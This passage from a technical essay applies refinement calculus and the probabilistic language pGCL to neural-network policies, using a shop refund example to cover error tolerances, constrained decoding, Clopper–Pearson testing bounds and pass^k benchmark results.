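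With this repair, a network with an error of up to €2 has to aim at least €2 below the full refund that the program r := v gave customers, to be sure of never overpaying. The repair also works only if the specification allows a range at least 2ε wide. If the shop promises r = v during the first 14 days, the range has no width and the tightened specification is infeasible for any positive ε. The Segway's correction has the same problem, so engineers would have to start from a looser requirement, such as a range of corrections that keeps the robot upright.

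### How tolerances accumulate

Suppose the shop later replaces N with a cheaper network M, whose refunds differ from N's by at most €1. N's refunds may be up to €2 away from v − 2.5, so M's may be up to €3 away and could be as high as v + 0.5. That would violate S2, although each replacement looked acceptable on its own.

In general, if Q conforms to P within ε₁ and R conforms to Q within ε₂, then R conforms to P within ε₁ + ε₂. To prove this, start with Approx(ε₁, P) ⊑ Q. Widening both sides by ε₂ preserves the refinement, so

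Approx(ε₂, Approx(ε₁, P)) ⊑ Approx(ε₂, Q) ⊑ R

Widening by ε₁ and then by ε₂ is the same as widening once by their sum, which gives Approx(ε₁ + ε₂, P) ⊑ R. Exact refinement steps add nothing to the total. Attala notes that conformance is not transitive, so two steps that are each within ε don't always give a result within the same ε.

The total can grow faster when another component uses the output. Suppose the shop deducts ten loyalty points for each euro refunded. An error of €2 in the refund becomes an error of 20 points, and rounding to a whole number of points can add another half. The factor of ten is the component's sensitivity L, the most by which it can multiply a difference between two inputs. If the incoming error is at most ε and the component adds at most η of its own, the outgoing error is at most

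Lε + η

Type systems for numerical programs use the same rule to bound rounding errors automatically. An example in *Numerical Fuzz* (2024) computes x⁴ by squaring x, rounding, squaring again and rounding again. Squaring has a sensitivity of 2 for small relative errors, so a number 1% too high has a square about 2% too high. As *Type-Based Approaches to Rounding Error Analysis* (2025) explains, the second squaring doubles the first rounding error from u to 2u, and the second rounding adds another u, for a total of 3u. If x has an error of u′, squaring twice multiplies this by four, and the bound becomes 3u + 4u′.

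In a loop, the error of each pass goes into the next. If every pass has sensitivity L and adds at most ε, the error after n passes is at most

ε(1 + L + L² + … + Lⁿ⁻¹)

For ε = 0.01, this gives:

| Sensitivity L | Bound after 10 passes | Bound after 50 passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| 1.1 | 0.16 | 11.64 |

When L is below 1, each pass shrinks the old errors and the total never exceeds ε/(1 − L), but when L is even slightly above 1, the bound soon becomes useless.

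This matters for the Segway because the motor speeds in one cycle affect the angle in the next, even though the controller itself has no memory. The proof compares the network and the original controller on the same input. After the first cycle, a robot using the network may lean at a different angle from one using the original controller, and the proof does not bound how far apart they will drift. Attala and colleagues leave the propagation of imprecision to future work.

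### Threshold decisions

A yes/no decision has no finite sensitivity, because even a tiny error can flip it near the threshold. Suppose the shop pays refunds of up to €100 automatically and sends larger ones to a manager. If the exact refund is €99.50 and the network returns €101, an error of only €1.50 sends the request to a manager when it should have been paid automatically. A tolerance of €2 can't be applied to that decision.

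The tolerance still helps away from the threshold. With an error of at most €2, the decision is certain to be right if the exact refund is below €98 or above €102. Between those values, the developer has to assume that either decision may occur.

Dijkstra's overlapping guards offer a way to write this into the specification. Let x be the exact refund:

if x ≤ 102 → pay automatically ▯ x ≥ 98 → ask the manager fi

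A program that compares the network's refund r with €100 satisfies this rule. If r ≤ 100, then x is at most 102, so automatic payment is allowed. If r > 100, then x is above 98, so asking the manager is allowed. The shop has to accept that nobody can predict the route for refunds near €100. If it needs an exact cut-off, it must calculate the refund exactly.

### Compiling a trained model

After training, a compiler turns the model into instructions for a particular processor, and this process resembles a refinement derivation. Absar gives the example of a matrix multiplication. At first, the compiler's instruction specifies the product but not the order of the calculations or where the numbers are stored. One step divides the calculation into small blocks, another assigns the numbers to memory, and later steps choose machine instructions. Each step settles something that the previous version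 left open, so by transitivity the final code should still compute the product. However, compiler developers don't normally prove each step, and the proof obligations remain implicit in the compiler's code and tests.

The derivation stops being exact when the compiler reorders a sum, because rounding can then change the result, as happens when batch sizes vary. *No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives an extreme example. If double-precision arithmetic rounds down and sums are evaluated left to right, 2⁵³ + 1 − 2⁵³ equals 0, but 2⁵³ − 2⁵³ + 1 equals 1.

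If the original program specifies one order of summation, a compiled version that adds in another order doesn't refine it. The developer can either weaken the contract to allow any order, which makes the sum a demonic choice, or keep the original order as the specification and treat the compiled version as conforming within a tolerance.

Szász and colleagues take the demonic view. They define the output of a deployed network as the set of all results its hardware and software could produce, and require every result to satisfy the property. They know of no verifier that guarantees this when the order of operations can vary. More precise arithmetic in the verifier wouldn't help, because the proof would still be about the network in exact arithmetic, not the deployed one. Fixed-point arithmetic, which has a bounded rounding error, is one possible alternative. The York proof doesn't cover the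 deployed network either, since it treats the network's values as real numbers.

In practice the differences are usually small. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Your Compiler is Backdooring Your Model*, show how a compiler might simplify

((0.1x + 0.3) − 0.1)/√1.0

to 0.1x + 0.2. The two formulas are equal in exact arithmetic but may differ after rounding. Chen and colleagues compiled three image classifiers with three compilers, for both an ordinary processor and a graphics processor, and compared 100 outputs in each case. The largest difference was never zero, and it ranged from about 10⁻¹² to 10⁻⁶. The predicted label was the same every time.

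A difference of that size would fit easily within the €0.50 margin that the shop left on each side of its refunds. If compilation changes a refund by at most η, the total error is at most 2 + η, and S2 holds as long as η is no more than 0.5. But the developer needs a proved bound for η, because the difference on other inputs could be larger than the largest seen on the 100 tested.

A classifier's label is a threshold decision, so a tiny change can reverse it when two scores are almost equal. In *ProCerDCL*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for such reversals by adding random noise to test images and comparing each compiled model with the original. In 817 of 840 checks, they concluded with statistical confidence that the two models disagreed on at most one in 1,000 noisy images. Four checks found a higher rate and 19 were inconclusive. In about half of the disagreements, the noise had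 already changed the original model's answer, which suggests many of these images were close to a threshold.

Some compiler errors have nothing to do with rounding. Li and colleagues reproduced a fault that made Torch-TensorRT replace a smooth method of resampling images with a cruder one. The compiled model labelled 52 of 10,000 test images differently from the original. With noise added, the two models disagreed on 6.5% of images, compared with about six in a million after a fix.

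Smaller faults may not change the predicted labels of ordinary test images. When Li and colleagues changed the weights of one layer by 2%, none of 1,000 test predictions changed, but disagreements on noisy images rose by half. A developer who compared raw scores instead of labels would probably notice such a fault immediately, because it should change the scores by far more than 10⁻⁶.

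## When the output is random

The York definition suits a network that makes the same small error every time. A policy that samples its output may give a good refund on one run and a bad one on the next, with probabilities that the developer can often calculate. Dijkstra's language can't express those probabilities. The probabilistic guarded-command language, pGCL, extends it with a single operator. The program S p⊕ T runs S with probability p and T with probability 1 − p.

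In the early 1980s Dexter Kozen developed a logic for probabilistic programs, but it replaced demonic choice with probabilistic choice. Without demonic choice, a specification could no longer leave a decision open, so there was nothing to refine. In 1996 *Probabilistic Predicate Transformers*, by Morgan, McIver and Seidel, combined both kinds of choice in one calculus. The standard account is McIver and Morgan's *Abstraction, Refinement and Proof for Probabilistic Systems*.

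### Averages instead of truth values

A postcondition is true or false of a final state. pGCL generalises it to a post-expectation, which assigns each final state a non-negative number, such as the refund in euros. A postcondition R becomes the post-expectation [R], which is 1 where R holds and 0 elsewhere.

For a program S and a post-expectation X, wp(S, X) is the average value of X that S guarantees, given the starting state. Since the average of [R] is the probability of R, wp(S, [R]) is the probability with which S is sure to establish R. The rules for assignments and sequences stay the same. The rules for choice are

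wp(S p⊕ T, X) = p × wp(S, X) + (1 − p) × wp(T, X)

wp(S ⊓ T, X) = min(wp(S, X), wp(T, X))

A probabilistic choice gives a weighted average and a demonic choice gives the minimum. Suppose the shop's assistant refunds either v or v − 5 on a €50 item:

| Post-expectation | (r := v) 0.7⊕ (r := v − 5) | (r := v) ⊓ (r := v − 5) |
|---|---|---|
| r | €48.50 | €45 |
| [r = v] | 0.7 | 0 |
| [r = v − 5] | 0.3 | 0 |
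| [v − 5 ≤ r ≤ v] | 1 | 1 |

The last row is the same for both programs because neither can produce an unacceptable refund.

For a specification statement, the universal quantifier in Morgan's formula also becomes a minimum:

wp(w:[pre, post], X) = [pre] × (the lowest value of X in any final state that post allows)

On a €50 item, S2 therefore guarantees an average refund of at least €45. If post allows no final state, there is nothing to take the minimum of. *Algebraic Reasoning for Probabilistic Action Systems and While-Loops* (Meinicke and Hayes, 2006) gives such cases, called miracles, the value infinity so that the calculus can include them.

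### Refinement over all post-expectations

The definition of refinement keeps its shape, with ≤ in place of implication. T refines S when

wp(S, X) ≤ wp(T, X) for every post-expectation X and every starting state

A refinement is therefore at least as likely as the original to establish any given postcondition. But McIver and Morgan point out that checking postconditions alone is not enough.

Suppose the shop's current program either refunds €48 or flips a fair coin between €46 and €50, and nobody knows which it will do. A new program flips a fair coin between €46 and €48. For every set of refunds, the new program's probability of paying an amount in the set is at least as high as the probability the current program guarantees. For instance, both guarantee a probability of 1/2 for a refund of €48 or more. But the current program's average refund is €48 either way, while the new program's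 is €47, so the new program is not a refinement.

A later step can turn this difference into a difference in probability. If the shop then enters each customer in a draw with a winning chance of (r − 46)/4, the current program guarantees a 1/2 chance of winning and the new one only 1/4. A definition based on postconditions alone would have accepted the replacement, and monotonicity would have failed.

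### Sampled policies

A weighted average of two numbers is never below the smaller one. If a ≤ b, then

pa + (1 − p)b ≥ pa + (1 − p)a = a

If a and b are the guaranteed averages of S and T, this proves that S ⊓ T ⊑ S p⊕ T for every p. *pGCL for Isabelle* (Cock, 2025) contains a machine-checked version of the proof that also lets p depend on the state.

The same argument covers a policy with many possible outputs. McIver and Morgan (2020), in *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs*, define wp for a draw from a distribution as a sum over its support, the set of outcomes with positive probability. Let N be a policy that draws r from a distribution D that depends on v and d. Then

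wp(N, X) = sum of D(r) × X(r) over every r in the support

If every refund in the support satisfies S2, this sum is an average of values that S2 already allows, so it can't be below their minimum. Hence S2 ⊑ N. Conversely, if the support contains one bad refund, N establishes the postcondition with a probability below 1, while S2 guarantees it with probability 1. The proof obligation for a sampled policy is therefore

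for all x and y, pre(x) and D(y) > 0 ⇒ post(x, y)

where D is the policy's distribution for the input x. The obligation depends only on which outputs are possible. A policy that refunds v with probability 0.7 and one that does so with probability 0.01 both refine S2, provided that v − 5 is the only alternative.

### Where refinement ends

Refinement removes demonic choices, so a program with none left should be impossible to refine further. McIver and Morgan prove that a program that terminates with probability 1 and contains only probabilistic choice is maximal, meaning that only equivalent programs refine it.

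To see why, let T be such a program and U a refinement of it. Take any post-expectation X that never exceeds some number B. For T, the averages of X and B − X add up to exactly B. U must guarantee at least as much as T for each, but U's guaranteed averages can't add up to more than B, because X and B − X always total B. So U has the same averages as T. In the refund example, raising the probability of a full refund above 0.7 would lower the probability of r = v − 5 below 0.3, and a customer could be relying on either figure.

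McIver and Morgan call these programs deterministic, even though the programs flip coins, because each one's distribution of outputs is repeatable. Anyone who runs such a program often enough from the same starting state will find the same proportions, to within statistical error. Once the distribution is fixed, refinement has ended, even though individual outputs still vary.

In the earlier example, lowering the temperature from 1 to 0 is not a refinement, because it cuts the probability of "47" from 0.12 to 0. Any guarantee that held for every possible output still holds, but the developer has to recalculate guarantees about averages.

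A developer can also resolve demonic choices to meet a numerical target. *Programmatic Strategy Synthesis* (Batz, Biskup and colleagues, 2023) illustrates this with the Monty Hall problem, a game in which a prize is equally likely to be behind any of three curtains. The contestant picks a curtain, the host opens another that hides nothing, and the contestant may switch to the remaining one. If the program leaves open whether to switch, the guaranteed probability of winning is 1/3, because the contestant might never switch. The method replaces this choice with "always switch", which raises the guaranteed probability to 2/3. It leaves the initial pick open because that doesn't affect the probability of winning.

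### Probabilities known within bounds

No real coin is perfectly fair, so a specification that demands a probability of exactly 1/2 is impossible to implement. McIver and Morgan instead specify a nearly fair coin by combining both kinds of choice:

(c := heads 0.49⊕ c := tails) ⊓ (c := heads 0.51⊕ c := tails)

A coin refines this specification if its probability of heads stays between 0.49 and 0.51, even if that probability changes from one run to the next.

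| Specification | Guaranteed probability of heads | Guaranteed probability of tails | Coins that refine it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fair coin | 0.50 | 0.50 | Only a fair coin |
| Nearly fair coin | 0.49 | 0.49 | Any with a probability of heads from 0.49 to 0.51 |
| heads ⊓ tails | 0 | 0 | Any coin |

Each row of the table refines the row below it. A developer who learns more about a source of variation can therefore move up the table without invalidating earlier proofs.

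The middle row suits a network whose logits are subject to rounding. If rounding can change a token's probability by up to 2%, a calculated probability of 0.7 means the real one is between about 0.686 and 0.714. The developer can specify this range as a demonic choice between the two distributions at its limits. If the model may be updated without notice, only the bottom row is safe, and only if the developer knows which outcomes are possible.

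Combining both kinds of choice makes some laws harder to use. Meinicke and Hayes show that a developer can't always move a demonic choice from after a random draw to before it, because a later choice may depend on the result of the draw. Combining them also complicates data refinement, because the usual proof method assumes that assignments commute with program fragments that use entirely different variables. *Forward and Backward Simulations for Partially Observable Probability* (Chen, McIver and Morgan, 2025) reports that they may not commute in the standard models.

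### The full-support problem

A sampled policy refines S2 if every output it can produce is acceptable, but a language model can produce almost anything. The softmax function calculates each token's probability from an exponential, which is never zero. A string's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so a softmax model gives every token string a non-zero probability, as *Language Models over Canonical Byte-Pair Encodings* (2025) states.

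Some strings are instructions for the shop to refund €60 on a €50 item. In exact arithmetic, plain sampling from a language model therefore never refines S2, however good the model's training. The same is true for any postcondition that even one string violates.

Training can make the probability of a bad string tiny. If a bad token's logit is 20 below that of the best token at temperature 1, its probability is at most about two in a billion. A service that handles a million refunds a day might then go more than a year between errors of this kind. That may be good enough in practice, but ordinary refinement requires certainty.

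More training data wouldn't remove the problem. As *Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (2023) explains, a model's final layer can express only a limited family of distributions. If the true distribution lies outside that family, a well-trained model learns the best available approximation, which may assign substantial probability to tokens that never occur in real text.

### Truncated sampling

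Many systems already discard unlikely tokens before sampling. Top-k sampling keeps the k most probable tokens, while top-p sampling keeps the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. *Sparse Text Generation* (2020) instead replaces softmax with a function that can give tokens a probability of exactly zero and learns from data how many zeros to output.

Truncation shrinks the policy's support, so the proof obligation may now be possible to meet. But truncation selects tokens by probability, not correctness, and the most likely refund may be wrong. The developer still has to prove that, for every input, no string the truncated policy can produce violates the postcondition.

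*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* gives a test that can prove some tokens have positive probability in the true distribution of text. This doesn't help the shop much, because real text contains many wrong refunds.

### Constrained decoding

Constrained decoding removes tokens because they would break a rule. At each step, the software works out the set V of tokens that could still lead to a valid output, sets the probability of every other token to zero, and rescales the rest. *Schema-Key Wording as an Instruction Channel in Structured Generation under Constrained Decoding* (2026) gives the formula

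q(i) = P(i)/Z if i is in V, and 0 otherwise

where Z is the total probability that the model gave to the tokens in V.

Suppose the assistant writes refunds in whole euros, one digit at a time, and the price is €50. S2 allows 45 to 50, so the first digit must be 4 or 5. After a 4 the software allows the digits 5 to 9, after a 5 it allows only 0, and then the number must end. Every refund satisfies S2, whatever the network's weights are. The developer proves this from a few lines of ordinary code, without verifying the network. Full support helps here because it ensures that Z is never zero. If the software truncated first and applied the rule afterwards, there might be no valid token left.

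The method works only if the software can check whether an unfinished output still has a valid completion. *Type-Constrained Code Generation with Language Models* (2025) uses an automaton in which every reachable state has a path to an accepting state, so a program that is well typed so far can always be completed into a well-typed program. *ChopChop* (2025) extends constrained decoding to conditions on a program's syntax tree. It proves that the method is sound, meaning that every finished output satisfies the condition, if the software's check of the condition is sound.

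Constrained decoding can therefore enforce a file format, a numerical range or a type system, but not helpfulness. If a language model misreads the price in a customer's email, the software will enforce S2 for the wrong price.

A specification also requires the program to finish. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* (2025) reports that constrained models, particularly small ones, sometimes repeat themselves forever without breaking any rule. The library Outlines, for example, could generate endless spaces in JSON, a common data format, until its developers allowed only one space. A length limit would also stop the repetition but might cut off an output before it was valid. The refund example avoids both problems because every valid number is short.

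### How constraints change the distribution

Constrained decoding keeps every output valid but can badly distort the probabilities. In an example from *The Parser Already Knows* (2026), a model gives equal probability to every string of five binary digits. The grammar accepts all 16 strings that start with 1 but only one that starts with 0, which is 00000. Rescaling the model's probabilities over the 17 valid strings would give each a probability of 1/17. But constrained decoding allows both first digits, so each keeps its probability of 1/2. After a 0, it forces four more zeros, so 00000 gets a probability of 1/2.

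*Mitigating Bias in Locally Constrained Decoding via Tractable Proposals* (2026) attributes this kind of distortion to a lack of lookahead. To get the right probabilities, the software would have to weight each token by the chance that the rest of the output is valid. *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding* notes that calculating that chance exactly is intractable.

The distortion is worst when the model would be unlikely to produce the required format on its own. In *The Hidden Cost of Structured Generation in LLMs* (2026), a model that would normally begin "The answer is 14." has to begin with a curly bracket instead. Z is then very small, so the distortion at that step, measured as log(1/Z), is large. The distortion from each step adds up over the whole output.

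This doesn't affect S2, which depends only on the support, but it does affect anything the developer measured before adding the constraint, such as the average refund or the share of replies that customers liked. The unconstrained policy was already maximal, so a constraint that changes its distribution produces a different program rather than a refinement of the original.

### A policy that succeeds 98% of the time

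When no constraint can enforce the postcondition, the developer has to accept a probability that the policy satisfies it. Suppose that, for every input S2 covers, the policy N gives an acceptable refund with probability 0.98. This is a stronger assumption than an overall pass rate of 98%, because a policy with that pass rate could still always fail on some group of items.

N doesn't refine S2. With the post-expectation [v − 5 ≤ r ≤ v], S2 guarantees 1 and N only 0.98. But N does refine a weaker specification:

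S2 0.98⊕ abort

Here abort is a program that guarantees nothing, so it may return any value or run forever, and wp(abort, X) = 0. The rule for probabilistic choice gives

wp(S2 0.98⊕ abort, X) = 0.98 × wp(S2, X)

N meets this bound for every X. Its acceptable refunds have a total probability of 0.98, and each contributes at least the lowest value of X that S2 allows. Its other outputs contribute at least zero. A policy that succeeded 99% of the time would also refine this specification, because abort may behave correctly. In effect, the specification requires S2 with probability at least 0.98 and allows anything otherwise.

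For a €50 item, S2 guarantees an average refund of at least €45, and N guarantees at least 0.98 × €45 = €44.10. But the specification doesn't limit overpayments, so the other 2% of refunds could be €1,000 each.

The shop can limit the damage by replacing abort with a weaker rule. Let

W = r:[10 ≤ v ≤ 200 ∧ 0 ≤ d ≤ 60, 0 ≤ r ≤ v]

The specification S2 0.98⊕ W requires a refund within €5 of the price in at least 98% of runs, and never allows a refund above the price. It refines W, so any code that relies only on 0 ≤ r ≤ v, such as the code for the cash drawer, is still certain to work. N has to satisfy W on every run, which constrained decoding can ensure.

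The probability can vary with the input. In pGCL it can be an expression over the state, so a developer could promise 0.99 for items under €180 and 0.95 for more expensive ones.

### Attaching the probability to the refinement sign

The shop could instead keep S2 as it is and say that N refines it "to degree 0.98". Ying (2003), in *Reasoning about probabilistic sequential programs in a probabilistic logic*, takes this approach, arguing that a yes-or-no notion of refinement is often too simple for probabilistic programs. In Ying's logic, if φ has the value a and ψ has the value b, then "φ implies ψ" has the value min(1, b/a), and a statement about all cases takes the lowest value of any case. Applying these rules to the definition of refinement gives

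S ⊑ₚ T when wp(T, X) ≥ p × wp(S, X) for every X and every starting state

By this definition S2 ⊑₀.₉₈ N. The arithmetic is the same as before, since S ⊑ₚ T holds exactly when S p⊕ abort ⊑ T. The choice of notation matters when a developer chains several steps.

If S ⊑ₚ T and T ⊑_q U, the definition guarantees only S ⊑_pq U. Two steps of degree 0.98 guarantee 0.96, and ten steps guarantee 0.82. Refinement to a fixed degree is therefore not transitive, and the developer has to keep a running product of the degrees. *A Model for Probabilistic Reasoning on Assume/Guarantee Contracts* (2008) has a similar relation between contracts. If one contract refines another with level γ, an implementation that satisfies the first with level α satisfies the second with a different level, which has to be calculated.

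McIver and Morgan keep the refinement sign unchanged. They would say that a coin "refines one which is within 5% of being fair", rather than that it refines a fair coin with probability 95%. Transitivity then holds exactly as it did for programs without probabilities. Losses still accumulate. If T refines S2 0.98⊕ abort and U refines T 0.98⊕ abort, then U refines S2 0.9604⊕ abort. But the reader can now see the loss in the specification, and each step still uses the ordinary laws.

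A written specification also records what kind of shortfall to expect. A coin with a 0.49 probability of heads refines a fair coin to degree 0.98, because 0.49/0.5 = 0.98, and N refines S2 to the same degree. But the coin always lands on heads or tails, while N might do anything in 2% of runs. This difference is clear from the written specifications, a nearly fair coin and S2 0.98⊕ abort, but not from the degree alone.

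### Deriving a biased coin from a fair one

Stepwise refinement works well for programs that use randomness deliberately. In *Correctness by construction for probabilistic programs*, McIver and Morgan derive a program that sets x to 1 with probability p and to 0 otherwise, using only fair coin flips. The shop could use this program to give a full refund with probability 0.7.

The first step in the derivation is to find two probabilities q and r whose average is p. (Here r is not the refund.) Flipping a fair coin to choose between a q-biased coin and an r-biased coin, then flipping the chosen coin, is equivalent to flipping a p-biased coin. For any post-expectation X, the weight on x = 1 is q/2 + r/2 = p, so the two programs have the same wp.

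This only helps if the new coins are easier to build. Choosing q = r = p would satisfy the equation without making any progress. McIver and Morgan therefore require one of the new probabilities to be 0 or 1, which needs no coin at all:

if p ≤ 1/2 → q, r := 0, 2p ▯ p ≥ 1/2 → q, r := 2p − 1, 1 fi

A fair flip then sets p to q or r. If the result is 0 or 1, the program copies it to x and stops. Otherwise it repeats the process with the new p. If p starts at 0.7, the first flip sets it to either 1 or 0.4. From 0.4, the next flip sets it to either 0 or 0.8.

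The loop law needs a small change, because no variant is certain to decrease on every pass. Here it is enough that each pass ends the loop with probability at least 1/2, so the probability of running forever is zero. The program needs at most two flips on average. The finished program also contains a demonic choice, because at p = 1/2 both guards are true and either branch may run. This choice is harmless, since both branches set q to 0 and r to 1.

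The same approach produces a program for any distribution over N outcomes that uses at most 2N − 2 flips on average. McIver and Morgan's earlier *Abstraction and refinement in probabilistic systems* derives a program that picks one of N numbers with equal probability. An inner loop uses fair flips to pick a number below the next power of two, and an outer loop tries again if the number is too large. For N = 6, the inner loop picks from 0 to 7 and the outer loop rejects 6 and 7. The proof of the outer loop uses only the inner loop's specification, so a developer can later replace the inner loop with any code that refines it.

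A derivation like this could produce the part of a language model's software that samples tokens. Once the network has calculated the probabilities of the next token, the general program can draw a token from exactly that distribution. But the derivation takes the distribution as given, and in a language model the distribution comes from the trained weights.

No law lets a developer derive those weights in the same way. In the coin program, the developer can use the equation (q + r)/2 = p to work out what to write next and to prove that it is right. Training also can't be a series of refinements from one network to the next. With exact arithmetic and a limit on the length of the output, a network that samples its output is a terminating program with only probabilistic choice, even before training begins. It is therefore already maximal, so any training step that changes its distribution produces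 a network that doesn't refine the previous one.

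## Testing a postcondition by sampling

To show that N refines S2 0.98⊕ abort, the developer needs evidence for the 0.98. A language model is too large for a verifier to check, so the developer has to run it many times and count the acceptable refunds.

Dijkstra argued that testing can show the presence of bugs but never their absence. One bad refund is enough to show that a policy violates S2, since S2 allows none. McIver and Morgan point out that a single bad result can't show a bug in a random program, because a correct program will also produce odd results occasionally. A policy that meets S2 0.98⊕ abort may fail 2% of the time, so one bad refund in 100 runs doesn't show that the policy violates this specification. Even five bad refunds fall just short of the usual 5% significance standard, because a policy with a failure rate of exactly 2% produces five or more failures in 5.1% of such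 tests.

### The exact binomial bound

Suppose each run fails independently with the same unknown probability q. The probability of at most k failures in n runs is

P(K ≤ k) = sum of C(n, i) × qⁱ × (1 − q)ⁿ⁻ⁱ for i from 0 to k

where C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i runs out of n. This probability falls as q rises. The Clopper–Pearson upper bound, named after two statisticians who published it in 1934, is the value of q at which the probability has fallen to a chosen level α, such as 0.05. With any higher failure rate, a result this good would have had a probability below 5%.

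If no run fails, only the first term of the sum remains, so

(1 − q)ⁿ = α, which gives q = 1 − α^(1/n)

For 3,000 runs and α = 0.05, the bound is 1 − 0.05^(1/3000) = 0.000998, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 0.1%. One failure would raise the bound to 0.16%, and three would raise it to 0.26%.

The 95% describes the method, not this particular network. Whatever the true failure rate is, the bound is too low only when the test has unusually few failures, which happens in at most 5% of tests. The standard error, √(p(1 − p)/n), can't replace the bound because it is zero whenever every run passes. Milletarì and Kundu (2026) warn in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* that this doesn't mean the true probability of success is one.

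### Rare failures

For small q, the formula gives n ≈ 3/q, so a target ten times lower needs ten times as many runs.

| Target failure rate | Runs needed with no failures | Time at one minute per run |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 299 | 5 hours |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 50 hours |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 21 days |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 7 months |
| One in a million | About 3 million | 5.7 years |
| One in a billion | About 3 billion | 5,700 years |

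Running tests in parallel saves time but doesn't reduce the total cost. A failure rate of 0.1% may also be far too high. A service that handles a million refunds a day could pass the 3,000-run test and still make almost 1,000 bad refunds daily.

Severe failures need much lower target rates. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) cites the US aviation target of one catastrophic error per billion flight hours. Demonstrating that rate by sampling would take about three billion hours without such an error, or about 340 years with 1,000 aircraft flying continuously. If the design changed, the test would have to start again.

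### What the bound assumes

The bound depends on four assumptions: independent runs, inputs drawn as in deployment, an unchanged model and a correct grader.

A deterministic network that receives the same request 3,000 times gives the same answer each time, so the repeats provide only one piece of evidence. Runs can also affect each other through a shared database. Li, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *One Success Isn't Reliability*, built a test environment called Thinkingbox that resets the data before every attempt, so changes from one attempt don't carry over to another.

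The inputs have to resemble those the policy will receive. If the shop's test set contains no customers who write "just after Easter", the bound doesn't apply to them. Milletarì and Kundu note that more attempts can't correct an unrepresentative mix of tasks.

A result also applies only to the version tested. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* makes this explicit by giving every certificate a scope that lists the task mix, the model versions and the arrangement of the agents. If a provider edits a hidden system prompt, the policy has changed and the old bound no longer applies.

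Graders sometimes fail correct runs and sometimes pass incorrect ones. Rabanser and colleagues used only 26 of the 50 airline tasks in τ-bench, the predecessor of τ²-bench, because earlier researchers had found errors in the other 24. Accuracy rose significantly without the faulty tasks, which had made agents look worse than they were. A grader that misses failures is more dangerous. If it misses a share m of them, the test bounds only (1 − m)q, so the bound on q is 1/(1 − m) times higher. The formula-based checker of Xiao and colleagues missed 13% of unsafe runs, which would raise a bound of 0.1% to 0.115%. If the specification omits a requirement, the grader misses every violation of it, and the test gives no bound on how often it is violated.

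The shop also has to count an empty reply as a failure, because S2 requires the program to finish with an acceptable refund. *Agent Behavioral Contracts II* describes an experiment in which a model returned 1,365 unusable replies out of 2,000, nearly all of them empty. The analysis covered only the other 635, and the paper warns that these may not be typical.

### No sample bounds a demonic choice

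The binomial formula assumes that there is a fixed q to estimate, and a demonic choice doesn't have one. Suppose the provider may run either of two versions of the assistant:

(r := v) ⊓ (r := v + 10)

The developer runs it 3,000 times and gets the correct price every time. The guaranteed probability of an acceptable refund is still min(1, 0) = 0, because the provider could switch to the second version on run 3,001. Even three million runs would not rule out a later switch. The change could also happen without malice. If the developer tests at night, when the server is quiet, daytime traffic may change the rounding and therefore the refunds.

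A developer who knows the alternatives can test each one separately and use the highest bound. The confidence is still 95%, because the highest bound can be too low only if the bound for the worst alternative is also too low.

This remedy fails if the choice can depend on a random result. In an example from McIver and Morgan, a program flips one coin, a demonic choice sets another, and the two should match. If the first coin is fair, testing with the second coin fixed at heads and then at tails gives a success rate of 1/2 each time. That is the correct guarantee if the demonic choice comes before the flip. If it comes after, it can always set the second coin to differ from the first, so the guarantee is zero.

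### Many runs or many inputs

The proof obligation for a sampled policy has to hold for all inputs x and all possible outputs y. Repeated runs on one input explore the outputs, while single runs on many inputs explore the inputs. In each of these tests, every run passes:

| Test | Conclusion at 95% confidence | Still possible |
|---|---|---|
| 3,000 runs on one input | The failure rate on that input is below 0.1% | Failure on any other input |
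| One run on each of 3,000 inputs | The average failure rate is below 0.1% | A rare kind of input that always fails |
| Ten runs on each of 300 inputs | The average failure rate is below 1% | A less rare kind of input that always fails |

Neither kind of test establishes that the postcondition holds in every case. The first allows rare bad outputs, and the second measures only an average over inputs, which is subject to the subgroup bound. The third test has 3,000 runs but only 300 independent inputs. If the network is deterministic, the nine extra runs on each input add no information.

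Milletarì and Kundu give a formula for the uncertainty of an average pass rate over M inputs with N runs each:

variance = (τ² + σ²/N)/M

Here τ² measures how much the probability of success differs between inputs, and σ² measures the average variation between runs on the same input. More runs per input reduce only the second term. In their simulation with 20 tasks and 20 runs per task, the standard error was 0.073. Treating the 400 runs as 400 separate tasks gave 0.025, about a third of the correct figure.

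For a fixed number of runs, the formula implies that it is always best to use as many inputs as possible, with one run on each. Repeating runs on the same input is useful when the developer wants to know which inputs are unreliable.

### Succeeding every time

Benchmarks increasingly report two measures of repeated runs. Pass@k is the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds, and pass^k is the probability that all k succeed. *Beyond pass@1* (2026) notes that pass^k equals pᵏ if attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p. The score for a whole benchmark is the average of the values for each task.

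Suppose one agent always passes half its tasks and always fails the other half, while another passes each task half the time. Both have a pass rate of 50%. But pass^8, the chance of passing a task on all eight attempts, is 50% for the first agent and 0.4% for the second.

Real models differ in the same way. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026) ran auditing tasks eight times each. Thinkingbox ran 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, 20 times each. Its grader checks the final database and rejects unwanted extra changes, much as the frame of a specification statement rules them out.

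| Benchmark | Model | Average pass rate | Passes every time |
|---|---|---|---|
| FinancialAuditBench, 8 runs | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% |
| FinancialAuditBench, 8 runs | GLM-5.2 | 29% | 16% |
| FinancialAuditBench, 8 runs | Kimi K3 | 29% | 0% |
| Thinkingbox, 20 runs | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% |
| Thinkingbox, 20 runs | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% |

GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 have the same average, but only GLM-5.2 reliably completes any tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 passed 44% of the auditing tasks on all eight attempts, never passed 13%, and was inconsistent on the other 43%. If every task had been equally hard for it, with a pass rate of 69%, it would have passed only about 5% of them all eight times.

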